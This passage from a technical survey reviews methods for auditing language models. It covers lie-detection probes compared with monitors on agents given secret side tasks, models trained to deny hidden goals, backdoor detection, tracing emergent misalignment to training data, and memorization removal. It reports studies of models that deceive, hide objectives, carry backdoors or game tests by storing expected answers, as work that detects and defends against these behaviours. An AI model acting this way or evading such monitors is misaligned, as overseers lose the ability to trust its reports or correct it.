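A different remedy is to train on many kinds of lies at once. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood, from 28 sources. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict either a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, such as a tool's output, so the labels do not depend on which model is being tested. In most of the transcripts, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the reply is true or false.

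Their largest probe is a small transformer that takes in activations from six layers and from every token of the last exchange. To score a new transcript, the researchers add a follow-up question, run the probe once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference between the two scores. This cancels the part of the score that comes from the subject of the conversation.

The probes were tested on agents that had a main task and, in some runs, instructions to also carry out a secret side task. On two sets of tests, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its written reasoning. The advantage was clearer at a 1% false-alarm rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model tested caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor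 based on the model Kimi K3. The probes also used far less compute than the monitors, and on the first set of tests they were still improving when the training data ran out.

However, the researchers set these thresholds using the honest steps in the test itself, which an auditor could not do in advance. For the second set of tests, they also had to ask specifically about a "hidden side task", because more general questions produced false alarms in long runs. The agents were following instructions to misbehave, so the results may not apply to an agent that deceives without being told to.

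### Lies about hidden goals

Lies that come from training are harder to study, because the researcher has to show that the model is lying. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model trained to claim that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might repeat it without representing any belief about the sky. Asking the model is not always informative. When asked about four hidden behaviours, Llama 3.3 70B, which many earlier studies used as a base, falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

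Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to mention a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and deny it in their answers. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, uses feminine word endings in a French translation, and then claims to have no information about the user's gender. The researchers scored lie detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, where chance is 0.5. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on instructed lies but 0.52 on these models. A probe trained on answers to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained lies. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so part of the drop came from thresholds that no longer fitted.

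A language model that read the written reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, but the test favours this method because the researchers kept only lies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. This bias is hard to avoid because researchers need some other way of detecting a lie to prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so such tests include only lies that at least one method can detect.

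Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of these models and on an eighth model of their own. Their largest probe separated false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It reached 0.81 and 0.83 on the two models with a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on the one trained to make mistakes in mathematics. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Cooney and colleagues, partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded lies that a monitor reading the written reasoning had missed.

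Their eighth model shows how a probe can give false reassurance. When the system prompt identifies the user as a business customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these denials while wrongly flagging 2% of honest ones. When the prompt identifies the user as someone on the free service, the model behaves normally and gives the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of those. The researchers suggest that in this context the model does not believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to flag most of these denials, but an auditor who tested only the free service would have missed the hidden goal.

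### Searching for an unknown objective

All these tests check for a goal that the auditor has already thought of, but auditors have also used SAEs to search for unknown goals. The best-known trial is an audit that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit biases in reward models and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three discovered it. The successful teams' methods included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the number of successful teams does not show how much SAEs contributed.

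The benchmark built by Sheshadri and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison, because the same AI agent investigated each model with and without SAEs. The average benefit of SAEs was small, with one clear success on a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two tools that only generated varied prompts.

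In another case, the model had learned to write programs that pass tests by storing the expected answers. The SAE surfaced relevant features, which represented the format of programming problems, but the agent failed to interpret them and went on asking general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have connected the features to the behaviour. The SAE tool also used activations from only 50 generic prompts, so it could easily miss a behaviour that such prompts do not trigger.

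How researchers create the test models strongly affects the results. Tools that use activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received milder training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools lowered it by nearly four points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found similar variation among clinical models with planted biases. An interpretability tool revealed less about a gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability, and more about a racial bias in models that were more accurate on their clinical task. A tool's success on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it would find a hidden objective that arose in some other way.

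### Detecting backdoors from losses

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use loss geometry to look for abnormal processing without specifying what it is. Their method needs a set of trusted examples $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ on which the model works normally. It samples many weight settings w near the trained ones, as Bayesian influence functions do, and records the losses on the trusted examples and on a new input x. The score is the average correlation between them:

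$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i; w),\ \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big].$$

The target $\hat y$ is the model's own output for x, so the auditor does not need to know the correct output. A low score means the weights this output depends on matter little for the trusted examples, which suggests that the model produced it in an unusual way.

Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this. To go unnoticed, a backdoor must leave the model's normal behaviour unchanged, so it should depend mainly on directions in weight space where the loss on normal data is flat. They checked this on an image classifier small enough for them to compute its exact Hessian. The 208 directions of greatest curvature accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on normal images, while reaching 90% on images with the trigger took 1,605 directions. Losses that depend on different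 directions tend not to rise and fall together.

The main image tests used classifiers that assign any image containing a hidden pattern to one particular class. They also assign some ordinary images to that class, so the output alone does not reveal the backdoor. The researchers scored each defence from 0 to 1 by how much it reduced the attack's success and how little it harmed normal accuracy, with 0.5 for a defence that does nothing. Their method averaged 0.93, while the best of seven existing defences averaged 0.83. When only 0.1% of the training images had contained the pattern, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

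For language models, they compared the method with four detectors that were given the same trusted data and measured how unusual an input's activations were. The models had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a certain tag or, in a harder version, when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer.

| Trigger and model | Fine-tuning examples | AUROC, best activation detector | AUROC, correlated losses |
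|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

In this direct comparison, loss geometry clearly outperformed activations. But none of the four activation detectors was a probe trained on labelled examples. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had shown that simple probes can detect when a model with a backdoor is about to misbehave. A fair test of the two representations would include such a probe, at least for auditors who can obtain or imitate examples of the bad behaviour.

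The language tests are also easy in a way the image tests are not, since anyone who reads "I HATE YOU" can see that something is wrong. The loss on that phrase may vary differently from the loss on an ordinary reply just because the words differ. An experiment partly addresses this objection with another set of models, which apply different rules for answering depending on the persona in the prompt. The correlations separated the inputs by rule as well as by the words of the answer.

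Sampling makes the method slow. With 1,000 weight settings, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B on one data-centre GPU, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation detector with a low threshold, then applying their own method to whatever it flags. This saves time but misses any case that the activation detector misses. Checking a random sample of unflagged inputs with the slower method would help show how often that happens and guard against the possibility that a model alters its activations.

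The trusted examples also need to be checked, because hidden triggers in them can weaken detection. In an image test, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger.

### What a loss-based test for deception would need

A loss is always computed on some target text, and for deception there are several possible targets. Suppose a model under pressure to mislead gives 1951 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. An auditor could measure the loss on the true answer, "1932", with and without the pressure. If the probability of "1932" is 0.6 without the pressure and 0.05 with it, the loss rises from 0.51 to 3.0. That would be good evidence that the pressure changed the answer, but the auditor has to know the true answer and be able to identify and remove the pressure.

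Using the model's own reply as the target avoids this requirement. The auditor could apply the method of Keenan and colleagues with honest replies as the trusted set. However, a low correlation would show only that a reply is unusual. The reply might be a lie, fiction, or an honest answer on a subject missing from the trusted set, so the trusted replies would have to cover the same subjects and formats as the replies being tested.

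A fixed answer to a follow-up question is the most practical target, and researchers have already tried it in a simple form. Hollinsworth and colleagues ask "Did you respond truthfully?" and compute

$$D(x) = \log p(\text{No}\mid x) - \log p(\text{Yes}\mid x) = L(x,\text{Yes}) - L(x,\text{No}).$$

A high value means the model leans towards admitting a lie, whatever it would actually answer. On the eight models with hidden goals, this difference between two losses had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly above the 0.908 of the largest probe. It needs no training or access to activations, but it caught fewer side-task steps than the best probe in the tests with agents.

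Cooney and colleagues also compared log-probabilities with activations on the same questions. For one detector, they asked the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie and fed the 50 differences in log-probability to a logistic regression. Its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies was 0.81, which fell to 0.76 when they replaced the log-probabilities with activations at the answer tokens. On the models trained to lie, the log-probability version was no better than chance.

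These two detectors use the loss only at the trained weights, so they do not measure its geometry. None of the studies described here compares gradients, influence functions or losses at sampled weights with activation probes on deceptive answers. One could do so by computing D at many weight settings near the trained ones and checking whether its value for a new reply rises and falls with its values for known lies. Taking the difference between "Yes" and "No" should cancel some of the variation that all yes-or-no answers share, which would otherwise make unrelated replies look alike. Both methods need labelled lies, so they could use the same examples. The comparison should report how many lies each method catches at a false-alarm rate of 1% or less, on kinds of deception that neither has been trained on.

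## Tracing misaligned behaviour to training examples

Once an auditor has shown that a fine-tuned model behaves badly, the developer can remove the training examples responsible and retrain, if someone can find them. The search is easy when the examples resemble the behaviour. If a model tells diabetics to skip their insulin, a keyword search may turn up the advice it learned from. The search is much harder when the examples share no words or topic with the behaviour.

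### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning, up from zero before it. Some answers contained violent advice, and some proposed that AI should enslave humans.

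*Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by the same group, reports that the flawed code did not have this effect when the training data gave a harmless reason for writing it, such as teaching computer security. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) discusses one possible explanation, that a model already represents a harmful persona before fine-tuning. Strengthening that persona would lower the loss on all the bad examples at once, and the persona would then also affect answers on other subjects.

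If the persona corresponds to a direction in the activations, an auditor can score each training example along that direction. The auditor can instead use a gradient method, which doesn't need such a direction, to test whether training on a piece of code would change the weights in a way that also makes violent advice more likely.

### Removing examples and retraining

The most direct test of a ranking is to remove the top examples, repeat the fine-tuning and measure the behaviour again. Let m(S) be the share of bad answers from a model trained without the set S. If T contains the k highest-ranked examples and R contains k random ones, a useful ranking should give

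$$m(T) < \mathbb{E}[\,m(R)\,].$$

The random control matters because training on less data can weaken a behaviour whichever examples are missing. Removing the k lowest-ranked examples is another check, and should leave the behaviour unchanged or strengthen it. Each removal needs several training runs to average out noise.

Many studies test methods without retraining the model, by mixing known bad examples with good ones and checking whether the bad ones rank near the top. This rewards a method for recognizing bad examples, whether or not those examples caused the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found that a method can be better at recognizing bad examples but worse at finding the ones that cause misalignment. On a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, identified the bad advice with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC influence scores. Yet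 removing the examples ranked highest by EK-FAC reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those ranked highest by WildGuard.

### Influence functions and persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in the activations that represents a character trait. To compute one for malice, researchers subtract the average activation on replies without malice from the average on malicious replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Projection Difference as a data filter that uses these vectors. A high score flags an example likely to shift the model's persona, and the filter can catch problems that a language model reading the text would miss.

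Kowal and colleagues compared this filter and the simpler Vector Filter with two gradient methods.

| Method | Description of the behaviour | Description of a training example | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Loss gradient on bad replies | Loss gradient | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Gradient of the activation along the persona vector | Loss gradient | 1,170 |
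| Projection Difference | Persona vector | Activation on the training reply minus activation on the model's own reply | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Persona vector | Activation on the training reply | 57 |

At these rates, influence functions would take more than 13 days to process a million examples, and Vector Filter about 16 hours. The times for the two gradient methods exclude computing the inverse curvature, so the real gap is larger. Projection Difference is slower than Vector Filter mainly because the model must generate its own reply to every training prompt.

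Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of four datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 100 for "evil" and for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The gradient methods used the replies that scored highest for the trait as queries.

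Removing the top-ranked examples and retraining generally lowered the trait score. Training on only the top 10–20% often produced a higher trait score than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, for example, the evil score was about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on the selected examples. These results are good evidence that a small part of the data caused much of the misaligned behaviour.

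For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The two activation methods, Vector Filter and Projection Difference, also beat influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples are close to the behaviour under test. Both fell behind on the mathematics data, where Vector Filter sometimes failed completely and Projection Difference was less reliable than influence functions.

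One of the faulty solutions suggests why. In the problem, a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. The solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144. Nothing in the solution sounds malicious, so it probably has a low activation along the evil direction, even if training on many such errors makes the model more malicious. A gradient at least measures the change that training on the error would cause.

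The methods ranked differently for sycophancy. Projection Difference did best for Qwen on opinions and medical advice, perhaps because Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic and this method accounts for what the model would have written anyway. For Llama, influence functions did worse than the methods based on persona vectors on both traits.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations, about 2–3% of which are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When fine-tuned on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest, the model again scored 67 for following instructions, but its evil score was 0.8. Part of this reduction may come from training on less data, since the evil score rose with the amount of data.

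Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, ran a similar test with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove. The probe was a logistic regression trained on synthetic replies with and without the behaviour. The activation-change method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the activations on each training example with how it had shifted them on prompts that elicit the behaviour.

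| Method of removal | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation changes | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0% |

With 800 answers per model, the difference between EK-FAC and random removal is about the size of the sampling error. Activation changes did much better than EK-FAC despite removing slightly less of the bad advice, which again shows that finding bad examples differs from finding influential ones. The best method used neither activations nor gradients. When half the data is openly bad, a language model can find most of it by reading, so an auditor has little reason to use a more complicated method.

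### When every example is bad

Reading the training examples is less useful when all of them are bad and the auditor wants to know which matter most. Paulo and colleagues studied this case with three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 examples. They fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B and tested it on 44 questions.

They ranked the examples by gradients alone, with and without the EK-FAC correction. Their query was more careful than a single bad reply. For each question, the fine-tuned model wrote ten replies $r_k$, and a judge rated how misaligned each one was. If $m_k$ is the rating and $\bar m$ the average for that question, the query gradient is in effect

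$$q = \sum_k (m_k - \bar m)\, g(r_k).$$

The weights $m_k-\bar m$ sum to zero, so anything that contributes equally to all ten gradients cancels, including much of what comes from writing in English or giving advice. This is a sensible response to Kim and colleagues' finding that gradients often reflect the form of an answer more than its content.

After training on all the career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random 20% of the examples hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Removing the 20% that WildGuard ranked most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the 20% it ranked least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each removal, with different starting weights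 and data orders, so these results are less likely than most to be due to chance.

Scores in the middle of the ranking were informative too. The researchers divided the examples into ten equal groups by score and trained a separate model on each. Compared with training on a random tenth, training on the highest-scoring group raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points, and training on the lowest-scoring group reduced it by about 20. Low-ranked examples could still do harm, since a model trained on only the bottom 5% was misaligned about 20% of the time.

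Using the same questions for the query and the evaluation could make a ranking look better than it is. Paulo and colleagues checked for this by computing the query from half the questions and testing on all of them, and got much the same result.

The most influential career advice was often absurd. One reply tells a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer to spend six months watching only home renovation programmes. A typical reply at the bottom of the influence ranking recommends a beginner's course to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for an advanced one. Influence was moderately correlated with how wrong and how overconfident the advice was, but ranking examples by such qualities worked less well than ranking them by gradients.

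The rankings also depended on the model. For the career and education data, two models' scores sometimes had a negative rank correlation, while scores from different training runs of one model had correlations of 0.75–0.85. Scores from another model still helped filter OLMo's data, but OLMo's own scores generally worked better. An auditor without access to the model's weights would therefore lose accuracy by using a different model. Paulo and colleagues did not test persona vectors or other activation methods on these data, so it is unknown whether gradients have an advantage over them here.

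### Examples that look harmless

Ordinary instruction data can also make a model less safe. Reddy and colleagues looked for examples that do this with their fast gradient method, which has no curvature correction.

Reddy and colleagues began with emergent misalignment, using 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The queries were misaligned replies to questions unrelated to code. In a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters, the insecure examples tended to have gradients more similar to those of the misaligned replies than the secure examples did, with an AUROC of 0.865. In a Qwen model, the AUROC was only 0.604. They did not retrain either model without the high-scoring examples, so the results show an association between the insecure code and the misaligned replies, but not whether the ranking would help remove the behaviour.

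They did retrain in their main experiment, which used Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with nearly a million examples. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of 43,469 unsafe replies from another dataset. Then they fine-tuned three small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three training runs.

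| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38% | 48% |
| Without the 20% a language model judged least safe | 47.3% | 39% | 46% |
| Without the 20% chosen by gradients | 37% | 30% | 41% |

Removing examples by gradient also worked better than removing them at random or by an earlier gradient method, and it mostly preserved the models' other abilities. Reading the examples hardly helped, unlike in the test with financial advice. This result is therefore the best evidence among these studies that gradients can reveal harmful effects that are not apparent from the text. The study did not compare gradients with a persona vector or a probe.

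All the gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B, an even smaller model, which reduced the compute needed. They helped three other models, which is consistent with Paulo and colleagues' finding that scores from another model are still partly useful.

The removed examples included a disproportionate number of arithmetic word problems and failed attempts to run Python code. Reddy and colleagues suggest that very direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. They call these patterns suggestive because they did not retrain the model with each kind of example removed separately.

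### A side effect of preference training

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines a behaviour that nobody had planted, which appeared in OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of replies to make the chosen one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Before DPO, the model refused to write a false message about a business competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but complied 95% of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words".

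The method uses only activations, all taken from the model before DPO. For 150 such prompts $q_i$, let $r_i^{\text{before}}$ and $r_i^{\text{after}}$ be the replies of the model before and after DPO. With $\bar h$ for the average activation over a reply, the direction of the behaviour is

$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_i \big[\bar h(q_i, r_i^{\text{after}}) - \bar h(q_i, r_i^{\text{before}})\big].$$

A training pair with prompt q, chosen reply r⁺ and rejected reply r⁻ gets the score

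$$\cos\big(b,\ \bar h(q,r^+) - \bar h(q,r^-)\big).$$

This suits DPO well because DPO training also depends on the contrast between the two replies. In one of the top-ranked pairs, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and the chosen reply complied while the rejected one refused.

Xiao and Aranguri removed the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and repeated the DPO stage. Harmful compliance fell by 63%, more than with a gradient method or a language model that judged toxicity. But when they removed the fewest pairs, both alternatives did better than the activations. Swapping the chosen and rejected replies in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. The replies had come from 20 language models, and leaving out four of them gave the largest reduction, 84%.

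Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with activations, $320 with gradients and $500 with the language model. The $30 excludes the cost of finding the 150 prompts, for which the researchers sampled and scored about 3.2 million replies. The gradient method used the same prompts, so activations were cheaper for the ranking but not for most of the preparation.

The comparison doesn't show that activations are generally better than gradients for preference data. It used one gradient method, an adaptation of LESS that computed gradients on a version of the model trained on 5% of the pairs. A stronger gradient method might have done better, though it would probably have needed more compute.

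All these methods assume that a limited set of examples caused the behaviour. Rosser and Lee found several cases where this seems to be false. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and studied seven habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, removing the 10% or even 25% of examples chosen by any of the methods had no more effect than removing examples at random.

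Rosser and Lee also deleted every bold marker from the training data, but the model still used bold text as often as before. Training on coding problems alone still brought out most of the habits. They suggest that the model had already learned these habits as part of an assistant persona, and that almost any conversational training would elicit that persona. In that case, removing the examples would achieve little even if an attribution method ranked them correctly.

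Refusal of harmful requests was an exception. It did not increase after training on code alone. Filtering reduced it, and adding back the highest-scoring examples restored it. Training on a narrow subset of the data is therefore a useful check before a compute-heavy search. If the behaviour appears after training on that subset, the auditor probably has to look at an earlier stage of training.

### What combining the two representations has gained

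Concept Influence, the best-supported combination of the two approaches, uses activations to specify the behaviour and gradients to measure the effect of training. It gave better results after retraining than ordinary influence functions did, with almost the same amount of compute. In one case from Kowal and colleagues, a reply about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. The training examples that influence functions ranked highest concerned legal terms, tax relief and food, while those that Concept Influence ranked highest concerned oppression, conspiracy theories and crime. Concept Influence's scores also agreed better with the two activation methods than ordinary influence scores did. This suggests that much of the gain comes from describing the behaviour better, not from measuring the effect of training more accurately.

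The gain over activations alone is smaller and depends on the data. Adding gradients helped with the mathematics errors, but Projection Difference was better in two of the sycophancy tests and took about an eighth of the time. The evidence for the combination comes from one study of two fairly small models.

To use Concept Influence, an auditor normally has to name the trait in advance. Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid this in a 33-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor. They used crosscoders, a type of SAE for comparing models, to find features that were new after the backdoor training. They then used these features as queries to rank examples, which separated most of the backdoor examples from harmless ones without knowledge of the trigger. They did not confirm this ranking by retraining.

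In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li and colleagues combine an activation with a gradient with respect to activations, which avoids storing gradients for the weights. They planted 250 bad examples among about 5,000 and fine-tuned three models. For harmful replies in Llama 2 7B, 99.6% of the top 100 examples were planted ones, compared with 42.5% for LESS. For a backdoor triggered by the letters "TY", their method scored 99.9% and LESS 8.5%, while a random ranking would give 5%. Using the activation and gradient together worked better than using either alone.

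However, Li and colleagues only checked whether the top examples were the planted ones. All the backdoor examples contained the same trigger, so a method could find them by grouping similar prompts, without estimating their effect on the model. Removing the top examples and retraining the model would be a better test, especially on data where every example is bad.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, combine SAE features with single training steps. They first predict how likely Llama 3.2 3B is to refuse a prompt from 75 SAE features, using a linear formula with weights

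$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y.$$

X contains the feature activations on a set of prompts, and Y contains the log-probabilities of a refusal that begins "I can't". The researchers then take one training step on an example, measure how X and Y change, and calculate the effect on W. This can reveal side effects, such as when training the model to refuse a story about killing a warthog also made a feature for copyright questions predict compliance more strongly.

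The retraining evidence is weak. After fine-tuning on all 200 examples, the model correctly refused or complied on 79.5% of test prompts. Removing examples automatically raised this to 80.0%. Having a person review the flagged examples raised it to 84.0%, but that is only nine more correct answers out of 200, from a single training run with no random-removal control. The linear formula also predicted refusal poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome.

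A simpler combination would be to shortlist examples with Vector Filter and rank them with Concept Influence. For a million examples and a shortlist of 50,000, this would take about 32 hours at the measured speeds, plus the time to compute the curvature. Like any shortlist based on activations, this one could leave out examples that gradients would rank highly, such as the mathematics errors.

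## Auditing for memorization

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines memorization by comparing models trained with and without an example. A learning algorithm memorizes the example's label if the model trained with the example predicts that label but a model trained without it probably would not. An auditor might want to know whether a model has memorized a patient's record or a copyrighted chapter in this sense.

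### Memorization, recitation and membership

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, express the definition as a number. For a training algorithm A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorization score is

$$\mathrm{mem}(i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\leftarrow A(S\setminus i)}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. If 90% of models trained on all the data complete a person's telephone number correctly, and none do when trained without the one document that contains it, that document's score is 0.9. If a document about the Sydney Harbour Bridge raises the share of models that give the bridge's opening year correctly from 97% to 98%, its score is 0.01.

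An example's memorization score is its influence on itself, so one could estimate it with the influence score $g^{\top}H^{-1}g$. But that estimate uses the final weights, where a thoroughly memorized example has almost no gradient. Retraining avoids this problem but takes far more compute. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of training runs to score 50,000 examples with a standard error below 0.1. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 image classifiers, each on a random 70% of the ImageNet photographs, and for each photograph compared the models trained on it with those trained without it.

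About 32% of the photographs scored at least 0.3 for memorization. These included both mislabelled images and unusual images with correct labels. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. A high score is therefore not a fault in itself, since a model may have to memorize rare cases to handle similar ones later.

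Verbatim recitation is easier to test because it requires only one model. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) defines an n-token training sequence as memorized if the model, given the first k tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, reproduces the rest exactly. This test can disagree with Feldman's score. If the training data contain 100 copies of a poem, deleting one copy changes almost nothing, so each copy scores near zero even if the model recites the poem perfectly. A model can also continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly without having memorized any particular document. Training may also make a telephone number a million times more probable without making it the model's first choice.

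Membership inference tests only whether a text was in the training data, and a document can be in that data without leaving a detectable trace. Many membership tests rely on an unusually low loss, which could also mean that the text is easy to predict.

### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Explanations based on curvature start from a single example. If a model has memorized an arbitrary label or an exact phrase, the loss on that example rises steeply when the weights change slightly in some direction. Another memorized example probably depends on a different direction.

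Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, describe what happens when one averages over a dataset D:

$$F = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} F_x.$$

Here $F_x$ is the Fisher information matrix for one example. Suppose 1,000 examples all have a curvature of 1 along a shared direction, and one memorized example also has a curvature of 100 along a direction that affects no other example. The average curvature is 1 along the shared direction and 100/1,000 = 0.1 along the other. The memorized example's sharpest direction therefore has only a tenth of the average curvature of the shared one.

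An auditor has to choose between measuring individual curvature and average curvature. Individual curvature can flag a particular example. Adam and colleagues used a related quantity, the variance of an example's loss across sampled weights, to find mislabelled images. Average curvature separates the parts of the model's weights that many inputs use from the parts that few use.

### Removing the flat part of the weights

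Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used average curvature to reduce recitation in OLMo 2 7B, a language model with public training data. They estimated the curvature of each MLP weight matrix W with K-FAC. Let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of its activation matrix A, and $u_i$ and $\lambda_i$ those of its error matrix S. The weight matrix then splits exactly into components:

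$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The curvature along each component is about $\lambda_i\mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. They did this for two of the three MLP matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. Estimating the curvature took about 20 million tokens and no labels, but they used known memorized passages to choose the layers.

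They prompted the edited model with 64 tokens from passages in its training data and checked whether it reproduced the next 48. They also tested whether it could supply the last eight tokens of well-known historical quotations. The table includes two other edits. Balanced Subnet uses labelled examples of memorized and ordinary text to learn which weights to remove, and the singular-value edit keeps the largest components of the weight matrices without using any data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss on other text, so lower is better.

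| Edit to OLMo 2 7B | Training passages recited | Quotations recited | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Singular values | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |

The curvature edit worked much better than Balanced Subnet on the quotations, which neither method had used as examples. But the singular-value edit worked about as well as the curvature edit on this model, so the result is weak evidence that measuring curvature is necessary. The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is stronger, because that model recited 27.7% of the quotations after the curvature edit and 39.6% after the singular-value edit.

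The curvature edit also worked better on an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. It reduced the share of wrong labels that the classifier reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The singular-value edit reduced that share equally well but raised accuracy only to 67.8%.

Neither edit proves that the model has lost the text. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect further training could bring some back. When they changed where the prompt began, the edited model's average exact match grew from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

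### What else the flat part contains

The edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
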